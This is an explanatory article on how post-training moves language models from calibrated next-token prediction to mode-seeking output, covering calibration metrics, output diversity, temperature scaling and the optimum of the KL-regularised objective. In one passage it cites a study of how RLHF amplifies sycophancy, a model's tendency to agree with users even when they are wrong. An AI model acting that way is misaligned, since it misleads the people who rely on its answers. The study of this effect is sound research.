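# How post-training moves language models from calibrated prediction to mode-seeking generation

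## What a language model's probabilities mean before and after post-training

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. In pretraining, developers produce a base model by training the program to predict the next fragment across an enormous collection of web pages, documents and code. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, largely by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders score highly.

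A model trained to predict text does best by giving each continuation its true chance of occurring, whereas a model trained on graded answers does best by always giving the answer that scores highest. A base model that splits its probability 70/30 between two answers may therefore produce the more likely one almost every time after post-training. Such output is usually called mode-seeking, after the mode, the most probable value of a distribution. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, nearly all of a model's answers to a question are the same or close variants. This is harmless or even useful when a question has one correct answer, but it is a problem for a forecaster who needs the probability of each outcome, or for a social scientist who uses a model in place of survey respondents.

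### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

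To produce text, the software draws one token at random from the distribution, appends it and repeats. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before converting the logits to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A 70/30 split stays 70/30 at T = 1, becomes about 84/16 at T = 0.5 and about 60/40 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1.

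In practice, users can't always undo this narrowing by raising the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o when it was asked to answer with set frequencies. On some tasks, the logits of the top two options differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. A temperature of 17 would also raise the probability of irrelevant tokens throughout the vocabulary.

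### From base model to assistant

A base model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with scraps of web text, including an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models produced the correct name, but post-training changed which continuations were likely.

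Post-training has several stages, and developers combine them in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to the tokens of chosen example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, then rewards the language model for answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the language model to widen the probability gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, relative to the gap in the starting model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem.

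Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-documented example of these stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The smaller base model, which has 7 billion parameters, was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. Olmo 3 Think then went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report that these three stages used roughly 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts, respectively. Another version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR.

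Post-training recipes vary. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used SFT and then RLHF. According to Lambert, some developers in 2026 train about ten specialist models, then combine their skills by having a final model learn from all of them. Leading companies publish less detail, though OpenAI's 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* still lists pre-training and reinforcement learning as separate research efforts. Post-training can take little compute relative to how much it changes a model. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, while pretraining its base model took 2.8 million. Post-training's share of compute has grown since then.

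The term "base model" has become a little less precise. Olmo 3's base model was trained only on prediction, but its developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the later part of its training text. Comparing a recent base model with its post-trained successor may therefore understate the effect of exposure to assistant-style text, since the base model has already had some.

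### Why prediction rewards honest uncertainty and grading does not

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. The model gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q. Pretraining scores the model by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so the expected loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). Now suppose an answer is sampled from the model, and a grader gives it one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. The expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

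| Probability on A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.580 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.660 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.700 |

Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 70%. Going to 99/1 more than doubles it, because the model then takes a very large loss in the 30% of cases where B is right. The points column rises with any shift in probability from B to A, so it is highest when the model always answers A and its probabilities no longer reflect the 30%.

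Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. As *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines the term, a forecaster gets the best expected score from such a rule only by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes less than log loss does. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.29 for a forecast of 99%.

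Letting the model say "I don't know" does not fix the grading if that answer earns zero, the same as a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is then never the best response, however unsure the test-taker is. The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering A in the example has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, and the model should abstain. With t = 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point, so answering A has an expected score of 0.4, and the model should answer. This is a real improvement, but it only gets the model to decide whether to answer, not to state its 70% probability. To get that number, a trainer has to ask for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, as *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*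 does. Reinforcement learning can use such a score as its reward, but the usual reward measures only whether the answer is correct.

Log loss rewards matching frequencies in the training text, which can differ from the truth. If 30% of the pages that discuss some question repeat a myth, the ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 30%. This problem is worse in SFT, which also uses log loss but rewards matching the distribution of the example answers. If the people writing the examples always choose A because A is the better guess, the best possible SFT model says A every time. SFT can therefore narrow a model's outputs without a reward model or grader.

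### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions come true. Kalai and colleagues use the classic example of a weather forecaster. On days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Similarly, when a calibrated language model assigns a probability of 70% to each of many answers, about 70% of them are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and it is separate from accuracy. A model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if it assigns every answer a probability of 50%.

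The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here is an invented model with a hundred answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
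| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.130** |

An ECE of 0 is perfect, so 0.13 is a noticeable failure, and nearly all of it is overconfidence in the lower two rows.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) review the known weaknesses of ECE in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and a model can score well even if its probabilities are uninformative. The invented model gets 70 of its 100 answers right, so if it assigned 70% to every answer, its ECE would be 0, but a user couldn't tell which answers to doubt. If it instead assigned 60% to the 50 answers in the upper two rows and 80% to the other 50, its ECE would still be 0, but its probabilities would be more useful. The Brier score does distinguish the two cases,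 at 0.21 for the first and 0.20 for the second.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) provides direct evidence that the training objective affects calibration. The researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so SFT repaired earlier damage. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so it is unclear how far the repair would extend to other tasks. The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards.

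### Entropy, diversity and distance

Entropy, −Σ p ln p summed over the possible answers, measures how spread out a distribution is. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61, a 99/1 split has 0.06, and a single certain answer has 0. Low entropy means that the model is confident, but not necessarily correct. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained an SFT version of Olmo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts with random numbers as rewards. Entropy fell slightly, while the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%.

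*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on real text. In the running example, the model that assigns 70/30 is entropy calibrated because both values are 0.61. The model that assigns 99/1 is far too confident, with an entropy of 0.06 and a log loss of 1.39.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it is sampled repeatedly on one prompt. It can be scored in several ways, and Karouzos and colleagues used four measures: the variety of word sequences, the distance between meanings, how much answers contradict each other, and the effective number of distinct answers. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. On a story-writing task, the word-level score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for Olmo 3 Think, while the meaning-level score fell from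 0.54 to 0.20. The post-trained model's stories varied more in wording but were much more similar in meaning, so the word-level score alone would have suggested that post-training increased diversity.

Distributional fidelity means that a model's outputs occur with the same frequencies as in a target distribution, which variety alone does not guarantee. One measure is total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. The TV distance from the target is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.30. A model that answered 50/50 would be more varied than the target but still have a TV distance of 0.20 from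 it.

The other common distance is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from P to Q is Σ P ln(P/Q). With P at 70/30 and Q at 99/1, it is 0.78, which is the difference between the two log losses in the earlier table, 1.39 and 0.61. In general, expected log loss equals the entropy of the truth plus the KL divergence from the truth to the model, so minimising log loss also minimises that divergence.

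KL divergence is asymmetric, so swapping P and Q in the example changes it from 0.78 to 0.31. The direction matters because reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started. The trainer maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model in training to the starting model, where β is the penalty weight. If a model started at 70/30 and now always answers A, its divergence is only 0.36 in that direction but infinite in the direction that log loss uses. A model can therefore drop an answer altogether and incur only a modest penalty. The smaller β is, the more the optimum concentrates on whatever earns the most reward. Some recipes omit the KL penalty, including the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 Think.

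### Four properties that people run together

Post-training can affect at least four separate properties of a language model: its calibration about facts, the variety of its outputs, how closely those outputs match a population, and the confidence it states in words. Any one of these can increase or decrease while the others stay the same. Writers often say that post-training "hurts calibration" or "reduces diversity" as if the two were the same problem, but they concern different properties.

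In the example where A is right 70% of the time, a model that always answers A and adds "I'm 70% sure" has no variety in its answers, but its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. The same probabilities also cannot serve both to simulate the public and to answer questions of fact. If 40% of the public believe something false, a model that simulates the public faithfully should give the false answer in 40% of its samples, while a model that answers questions of fact should never give it.

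The probabilities a real model states can also differ from how often it produces each output. After GPT-4o failed to produce a 70/30 mix over 200 calls, Jang and colleagues asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, and it wrote 70% and 30%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that either token probabilities or verbalised probabilities, which a model writes in its answer, can be well calibrated when the other is not. Most users see only the text, not the token probabilities. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on the link between variety at the level of words or tokens and verbalised confidence.

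Less variety can also be what the developers wanted. A base model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong in many different ways has a high diversity score, but that diversity isn't useful. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of single attempts and Olmo 3 Think in 93%, so much of the lost variety there consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of wrong answers from a narrower range of correct ones by measuring diversity over all sampled answers and then over only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the drop in diversity remained among correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, 83% remained. Removing errors therefore accounts for most of the loss on MBPP but very little of it on IFEval.

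Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether post-training reduces the variety of acceptable outputs, probably because they used different tasks. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of the literature on diversity, lists a 2025 experiment on code generation by Shypula and colleagues. Models tuned on preferences varied less in wording and syntax than base models but produced a wider range of working programs that did different things, mainly because more of their programs were valid. The overview also lists 2025 work by Sorensen and colleagues, who used tasks with many acceptable answers and found that post-trained models covered fewer of them. Broken code is easy to write, so base models produce a lot of invalid output that post-training can remove. When most answers are already acceptable, there is much less error to remove, and a drop in variety is more likely to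 mean that acceptable answers have been lost.

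## GPT-4's calibration, and why base models are calibrated

The evidence that post-training harmed GPT-4's calibration is a pair of plots in Figure 8 of OpenAI's 2023 technical report. The model is long out of date, but papers on calibration, including several from 2026, still cite the plots.

OpenAI tested calibration on a subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. It took the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, sorted them into bins, and plotted how often the letters in each bin were right. For the pre-trained model, the points lie close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. The ECE, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The bins hold all four letters of every question. If the ECE does too, it includes many wrong options to which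 both models gave almost no probability, and the gap for the letter that the model preferred could be larger.

Post-training made GPT-4's probabilities a poorer guide to when it was right, but it did not make the model worse at answering. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams in the report, the base and post-trained models did equally well on average. Post-training also greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

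The plots cover one model and one question format, in which a single token is the whole answer. They don't show whether GPT-4 was calibrated when it wrote a sentence, or when a user asked it to give its confidence as a percentage. They also don't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. OpenAI disclosed that it used RLHF, with extra rewards from classifiers that checked whether the model refused the right requests, but withheld the data and the details of the method.

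### Whether a higher temperature repairs the damage

A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had seen the same problem and found a simple repair. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options by letter and the model answered with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. But even a base model's calibration depended on the format, and it got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

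The RLHF versions of these models looked miscalibrated at first. Using a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed this on several sets of questions.

Suppose RLHF had simply multiplied every gap between logits by 2.5. A 70/30 split would become about 89/11, and a 60/40 split about 73/27. A temperature of 2.5 would reverse both changes exactly, because the model would still be more confident in the first answer than in the second. But if training had pushed both splits to 99/1, no temperature could make them different again. The success of a single temperature is therefore good evidence that RLHF mostly rescaled the information in these models rather than destroying it.

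This may not hold for models with much more reinforcement learning, as Kadavath and colleagues warned. The distortion can also vary from one prediction to the next, so Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained an add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the performance gains from RLHF.

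Post-training can also make a model's answers depend more on how a question is worded, which is harder to undo. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found this when it compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 on rephrased questions. Rephrasing barely improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that its probabilities were already well calibrated for any single phrasing. Some of the uncertainty in a base model's probabilities for one prompt may therefore reappear in a chat model as different confident answers to different wordings. A user who asks only once wouldn't see this uncertainty, and raising the temperature wouldn't reliably restore it.

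Fitting a temperature also requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes fitting from the more common practice of adjusting temperature by hand until the text seems varied enough. Fitting also doesn't correct how models express confidence in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still preferred confident phrases to hedged ones at the maximum temperature.

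### Measuring confidence in free-text answers

Most questions that people ask have no lettered options. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These are different strings with different probabilities, and none of those probabilities is the model's confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in the meaning of an answer as follows:

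1. Give the model the question, along with five example questions and answers, and sample 50 answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. For most mathematics questions, a program extracts and compares the final results. For trivia, a second language model judges whether two answers are equivalent, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".
3. Treat the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the model's confidence.
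4. Repeat this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and compare confidence with accuracy.

If 35 of the 50 samples mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is "semantically calibrated" if confidence measured this way matches its accuracy. Pretraining scores individual tokens and never groups answers by meaning, so there is no obvious reason to expect a base model to pass this test.

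### Why next-token prediction produces calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a simple adjustment would reduce a miscalibrated model's log loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its largest group of strings has 70% of the probability. Whenever confidence is 70%, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in that group by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities so that they total 1. This lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the expected log loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023 per question. The reduction is small, but it requires no new facts about the world.

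The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no rule of this kind, which adjusts the top group according to its confidence, can lower the loss. This holds for any way of grouping answers.

The argument then assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, so no simple correction remains at the end. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is as good as possible, and related work has proved versions of it for simpler settings. It also helps explain why image classifiers are often overconfident. Their developers care about accuracy and may keep training after the loss on unseen images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models closely watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises.

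But a correction that is simple to describe may still be hard for a language model to apply, because the model writes one token at a time. To make Paris less likely, it must lower the probability of starting with "Paris" and adjust the probabilities of openings such as "The capital", which could lead to Paris or another city. It can adjust these by the right amount only if it can estimate, at each point in the sentence, how likely it is to give Paris as the answer. The paper proves that a model with these estimates needs only a small extra computation to apply the correction.

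Calibration therefore depends on whether the model can predict, from the question, how its own answers would divide among the possible meanings. It can do this without identifying the right answer. This is plausible for a trivia question, but much less so for a long mathematics problem, where the result depends on working that the model hasn't written yet.

The theory applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so it allows base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because people often get them wrong. It also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer, because getting the probability of every possible answer right would require far more corrections than a model could plausibly learn. A base model can be right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident and still divide the other 30% wrongly among the remaining answers, which matters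 if its samples are meant to match a real population.

### Tests on base and post-trained models

The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The prompts asked the models to answer with a word or phrase, with a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

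Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Small models made more mistakes, but their confidence was lower to match. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size when they measured the probabilities of answer letters. The newer study, which grouped answers by meaning instead, found no such trend.

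Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, since SFT uses log loss and DPO doesn't. This comparison is a cleaner test than the GPT-4 plots because the training stages are known, but it covers only one family of models.

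Chain-of-thought reasoning made even base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoning attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in the most common answer is then 60%, but on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter wasn't the cause.

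The researchers also directly tested the condition the theory depends on. They trained small add-ons for base models from the Qwen2.5 family to predict, from the question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. The model was usually well calibrated when the add-on predicted this well, and calibration was poor when it predicted badly, which happened mostly in the chain-of-thought runs. This supports the theory more strongly than the pattern across models does, since other theories might also explain that pattern, but it rests on 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset.

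Chain of thought doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, from 0.271 to 0.212 by adding "Let's think step by step" to its prompts. They used factual questions, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues tested chain of thought only on mathematics. The two results are compatible because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reasoning, but also doesn't predict that reasoning will always make it worse. If a model starts out overconfident, a change that makes its answers more varied can bring its confidence closer to its accuracy.

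### Whether supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration

The theory suggests that SFT should be fairly safe for calibration, and the Mistral comparison supports this. So does *Know When You're Wrong*, in which Xie and colleagues used SFT to repair the calibration of a reinforcement-trained model. After SFT, the model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of a copy given more reinforcement learning instead. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.879 for the SFT model and 0.809 for the copy. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

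Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three base models on general instruction data, then tested them on two multiple-choice exams, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. The table gives the ECE for models tuned on one of the instruction datasets, Tulu3Mixture.

| Exam | Model | Base | SFT | SFT with label smoothing |
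|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU | Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| GlobalMMLU | Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| GlobalMMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| MMLU-ProX | Gemma2-2B | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| MMLU-ProX | Mistral-7B | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| MMLU-ProX | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

SFT increased the error in five of the six rows, all except Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX. The worst case came from another instruction dataset, OpenHermes, which raised Gemma2-2B's ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.051 to 0.317. Accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, while the entropy of the model's answers fell by nearly half. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, SFT made models more confident without making them more accurate.

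There is reason for some scepticism about the low starting calibration errors, because the base models got only 33% to 43% of the GlobalMMLU questions right, and guessing would get 25%. A model that knows so little can achieve a low ECE by giving all four options similar probabilities, so part of the calibration lost in SFT was just the models being unsure of answers they didn't know. Even so, that uncertainty is better for a user than unfounded confidence.

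The training data probably explain most of the disagreement. Log loss pushes a model towards calibration on text like its training text. Xie and colleagues tested on the tasks they had trained on, and for tasks with free-text answers they used the model's own correct solutions as training examples. Huang and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions, often in languages that the instructions didn't include. Nothing in that training penalised overconfidence on the exam. If so, SFT can preserve or repair calibration on the kinds of questions it covers but does little for calibration on others. The Mistral comparison fits this explanation less well, because its SFT version was also trained on general instructions but stayed better calibrated than the DPO version.

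Label smoothing, the remedy in the last column, changes the target that SFT trains towards. Ordinary SFT treats the next token in the example as 100% correct. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target gives that token 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over all the options. Smoothing reduced the error in every row and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but in four of the six rows the smoothed model was still worse calibrated than the base model. Smoothing biases the model slightly towards underconfidence. If A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that fits the smoothed targets as well as possible gives A 68% and B 32%, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.68. This bias offsets overconfidence, so the right amount of smoothing depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be.

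The chat format may be another cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from the user. A test that supplies answers to a chat model may therefore give different results depending on whether the answers appear in the model's turn or the user's.

### When calibration error improves but confidence becomes useless

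Matta and colleagues also report a case where RLHF seems to have improved calibration. They compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version that Nvidia trained further with RLHF. For each of 200 SimpleQA questions, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5, grouped them by meaning, and used each group's share of the samples as its confidence. They measured error as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which penalises large gaps more than ECE does, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above. The error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498. The RLHF model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

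Calibration error doesn't capture this loss. Xie and colleagues saw a milder version of the pattern when they gave their model more reinforcement learning. Its ECE fell slightly, to 0.135. They attribute the drop to the model getting more answers right while staying just as confident, which made it less overconfident.

But the Nemotron result is weak evidence about RLHF in general. Matta and colleagues describe the comparison model as Llama-3.1-70B, but their detailed results list the same two figures, 0.365 and 0.591, under Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. Nemotron didn't start from a base model either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built it by applying RLHF to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as described in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The comparison therefore shows the effect of an extra round of RLHF, possibly combined with a change of Llama version, and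 gives little evidence about the step from a base model to an assistant.

The sample is also small. If each of the 200 questions counts once, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.04, so chance could explain much of the 0.09 drop. The starting AUROC of 0.591 was already poor. The result justifies measuring both properties in a larger study that begins with a base model.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

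A more direct remedy is to train for calibration, as Xiao and colleagues did in *Restoring calibration for aligned large language models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). They argue that preference training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on the preferred answer, and that the model then does the same on factual questions, which makes it overconfident. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model further on questions from the field where people will use it, all with known answers.

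According to Xiao and colleagues, this kind of fine-tuning is enough to make a model well calibrated without losing accuracy, up to a certain point. If developers keep fine-tuning for higher accuracy, the model passes that point and its calibration starts to suffer. They then add a penalty for calibration error to the training loss, which keeps the error low while the model continues to learn.

The method needs labelled questions from the right field, and the multilingual results give reason to doubt that it would help much beyond those questions. Fitting a temperature also needs labelled questions, but it takes much less compute and never changes which option the model ranks first. It makes sense to try fitting a temperature first, and to turn to fine-tuning if training has left the model's confidence unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because rescaling can't restore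 that distinction.

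## Why training on reward concentrates probability

Training on reward can narrow a model's answers even when the reward is accurate and the training works perfectly, because a narrow distribution often maximises the training objective. In RLHF, the objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a single question, it is:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sums run over all possible answers y. R(y) is the reward for an answer, π(y) is its probability under the model being trained, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. Developers usually start from an SFT model, but the mathematics is the same for a base model, so π₀ can represent the base model's probabilities.

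### The distribution that maximises the objective

The best possible π follows in three steps:

1. Rewrite R(y) as β ln exp(R(y)/β). The two sums then combine into −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))].
2. Let Z be the total of π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, and let G(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, so that G adds up to 1. The objective becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to G.
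3. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals G.

The optimum is the base probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A scores 0.1 higher than the other two. At β = 0.1, A's weight relative to B and C grows by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.72, and its probability rises to 0.73. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and A's probability rises to 0.99995. If all three answers score the same, their relative weights don't change, so the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever β is.

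Only the reward gap divided by β matters. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless you know the scale of the rewards.

The size of the shift also depends on the base model's uncertainty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this optimum to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It finds that the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the base probability of the sycophantic behaviour, so a base model that is very unlikely to be sycophantic should barely change. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, an answer with a base probability of 50% rises to 73%, but one at 1% rises only to 2.7%. When β is small, a low base probability no longer prevents a large shift. At β = 0.01, the same gap raises the answer from 1% to more than 99%.

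### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the updated belief. Without the KL penalty, the paper points out, the optimum puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, however small its lead, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The paper argues that the penalty turns a search for the single best answer into an update of a whole distribution, which is why RLHF can preserve some of the base model's fluency and variety.

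In the Bayesian reading, training can go wrong because the trainer chooses a bad target distribution or because the training fails to reach a good one. The target also doesn't have to concentrate probability on a favourite answer. If the only requirement is that the model never gives answer C, the target can remove C and keep the other two answers in their original ratio, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

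The Bayesian interpretation also shows that a small β is a strong assumption. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in reward counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. At β = 0.01, the same lead counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1, although nobody has learned anything more about A. Calling the result a Bayesian update therefore doesn't justify its confidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β.

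### Whether the direction of the KL penalty causes the collapse

A common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, from the model to the target, penalizes a model only slightly for dropping an answer, and Lambert links it to mode seeking. Forward KL, the direction that log loss uses, gives a substantial penalty for dropping an answer, so people often describe it as mass-covering. On this view, switching to forward KL should preserve variety.

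GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their targets. If a statistician fits one bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it across both. But a language model can give almost any probability to each answer. If it matches the target exactly, both divergences are zero, and the direction makes no difference. The model's output is then only as spread out as the target, which is often narrow with common settings.

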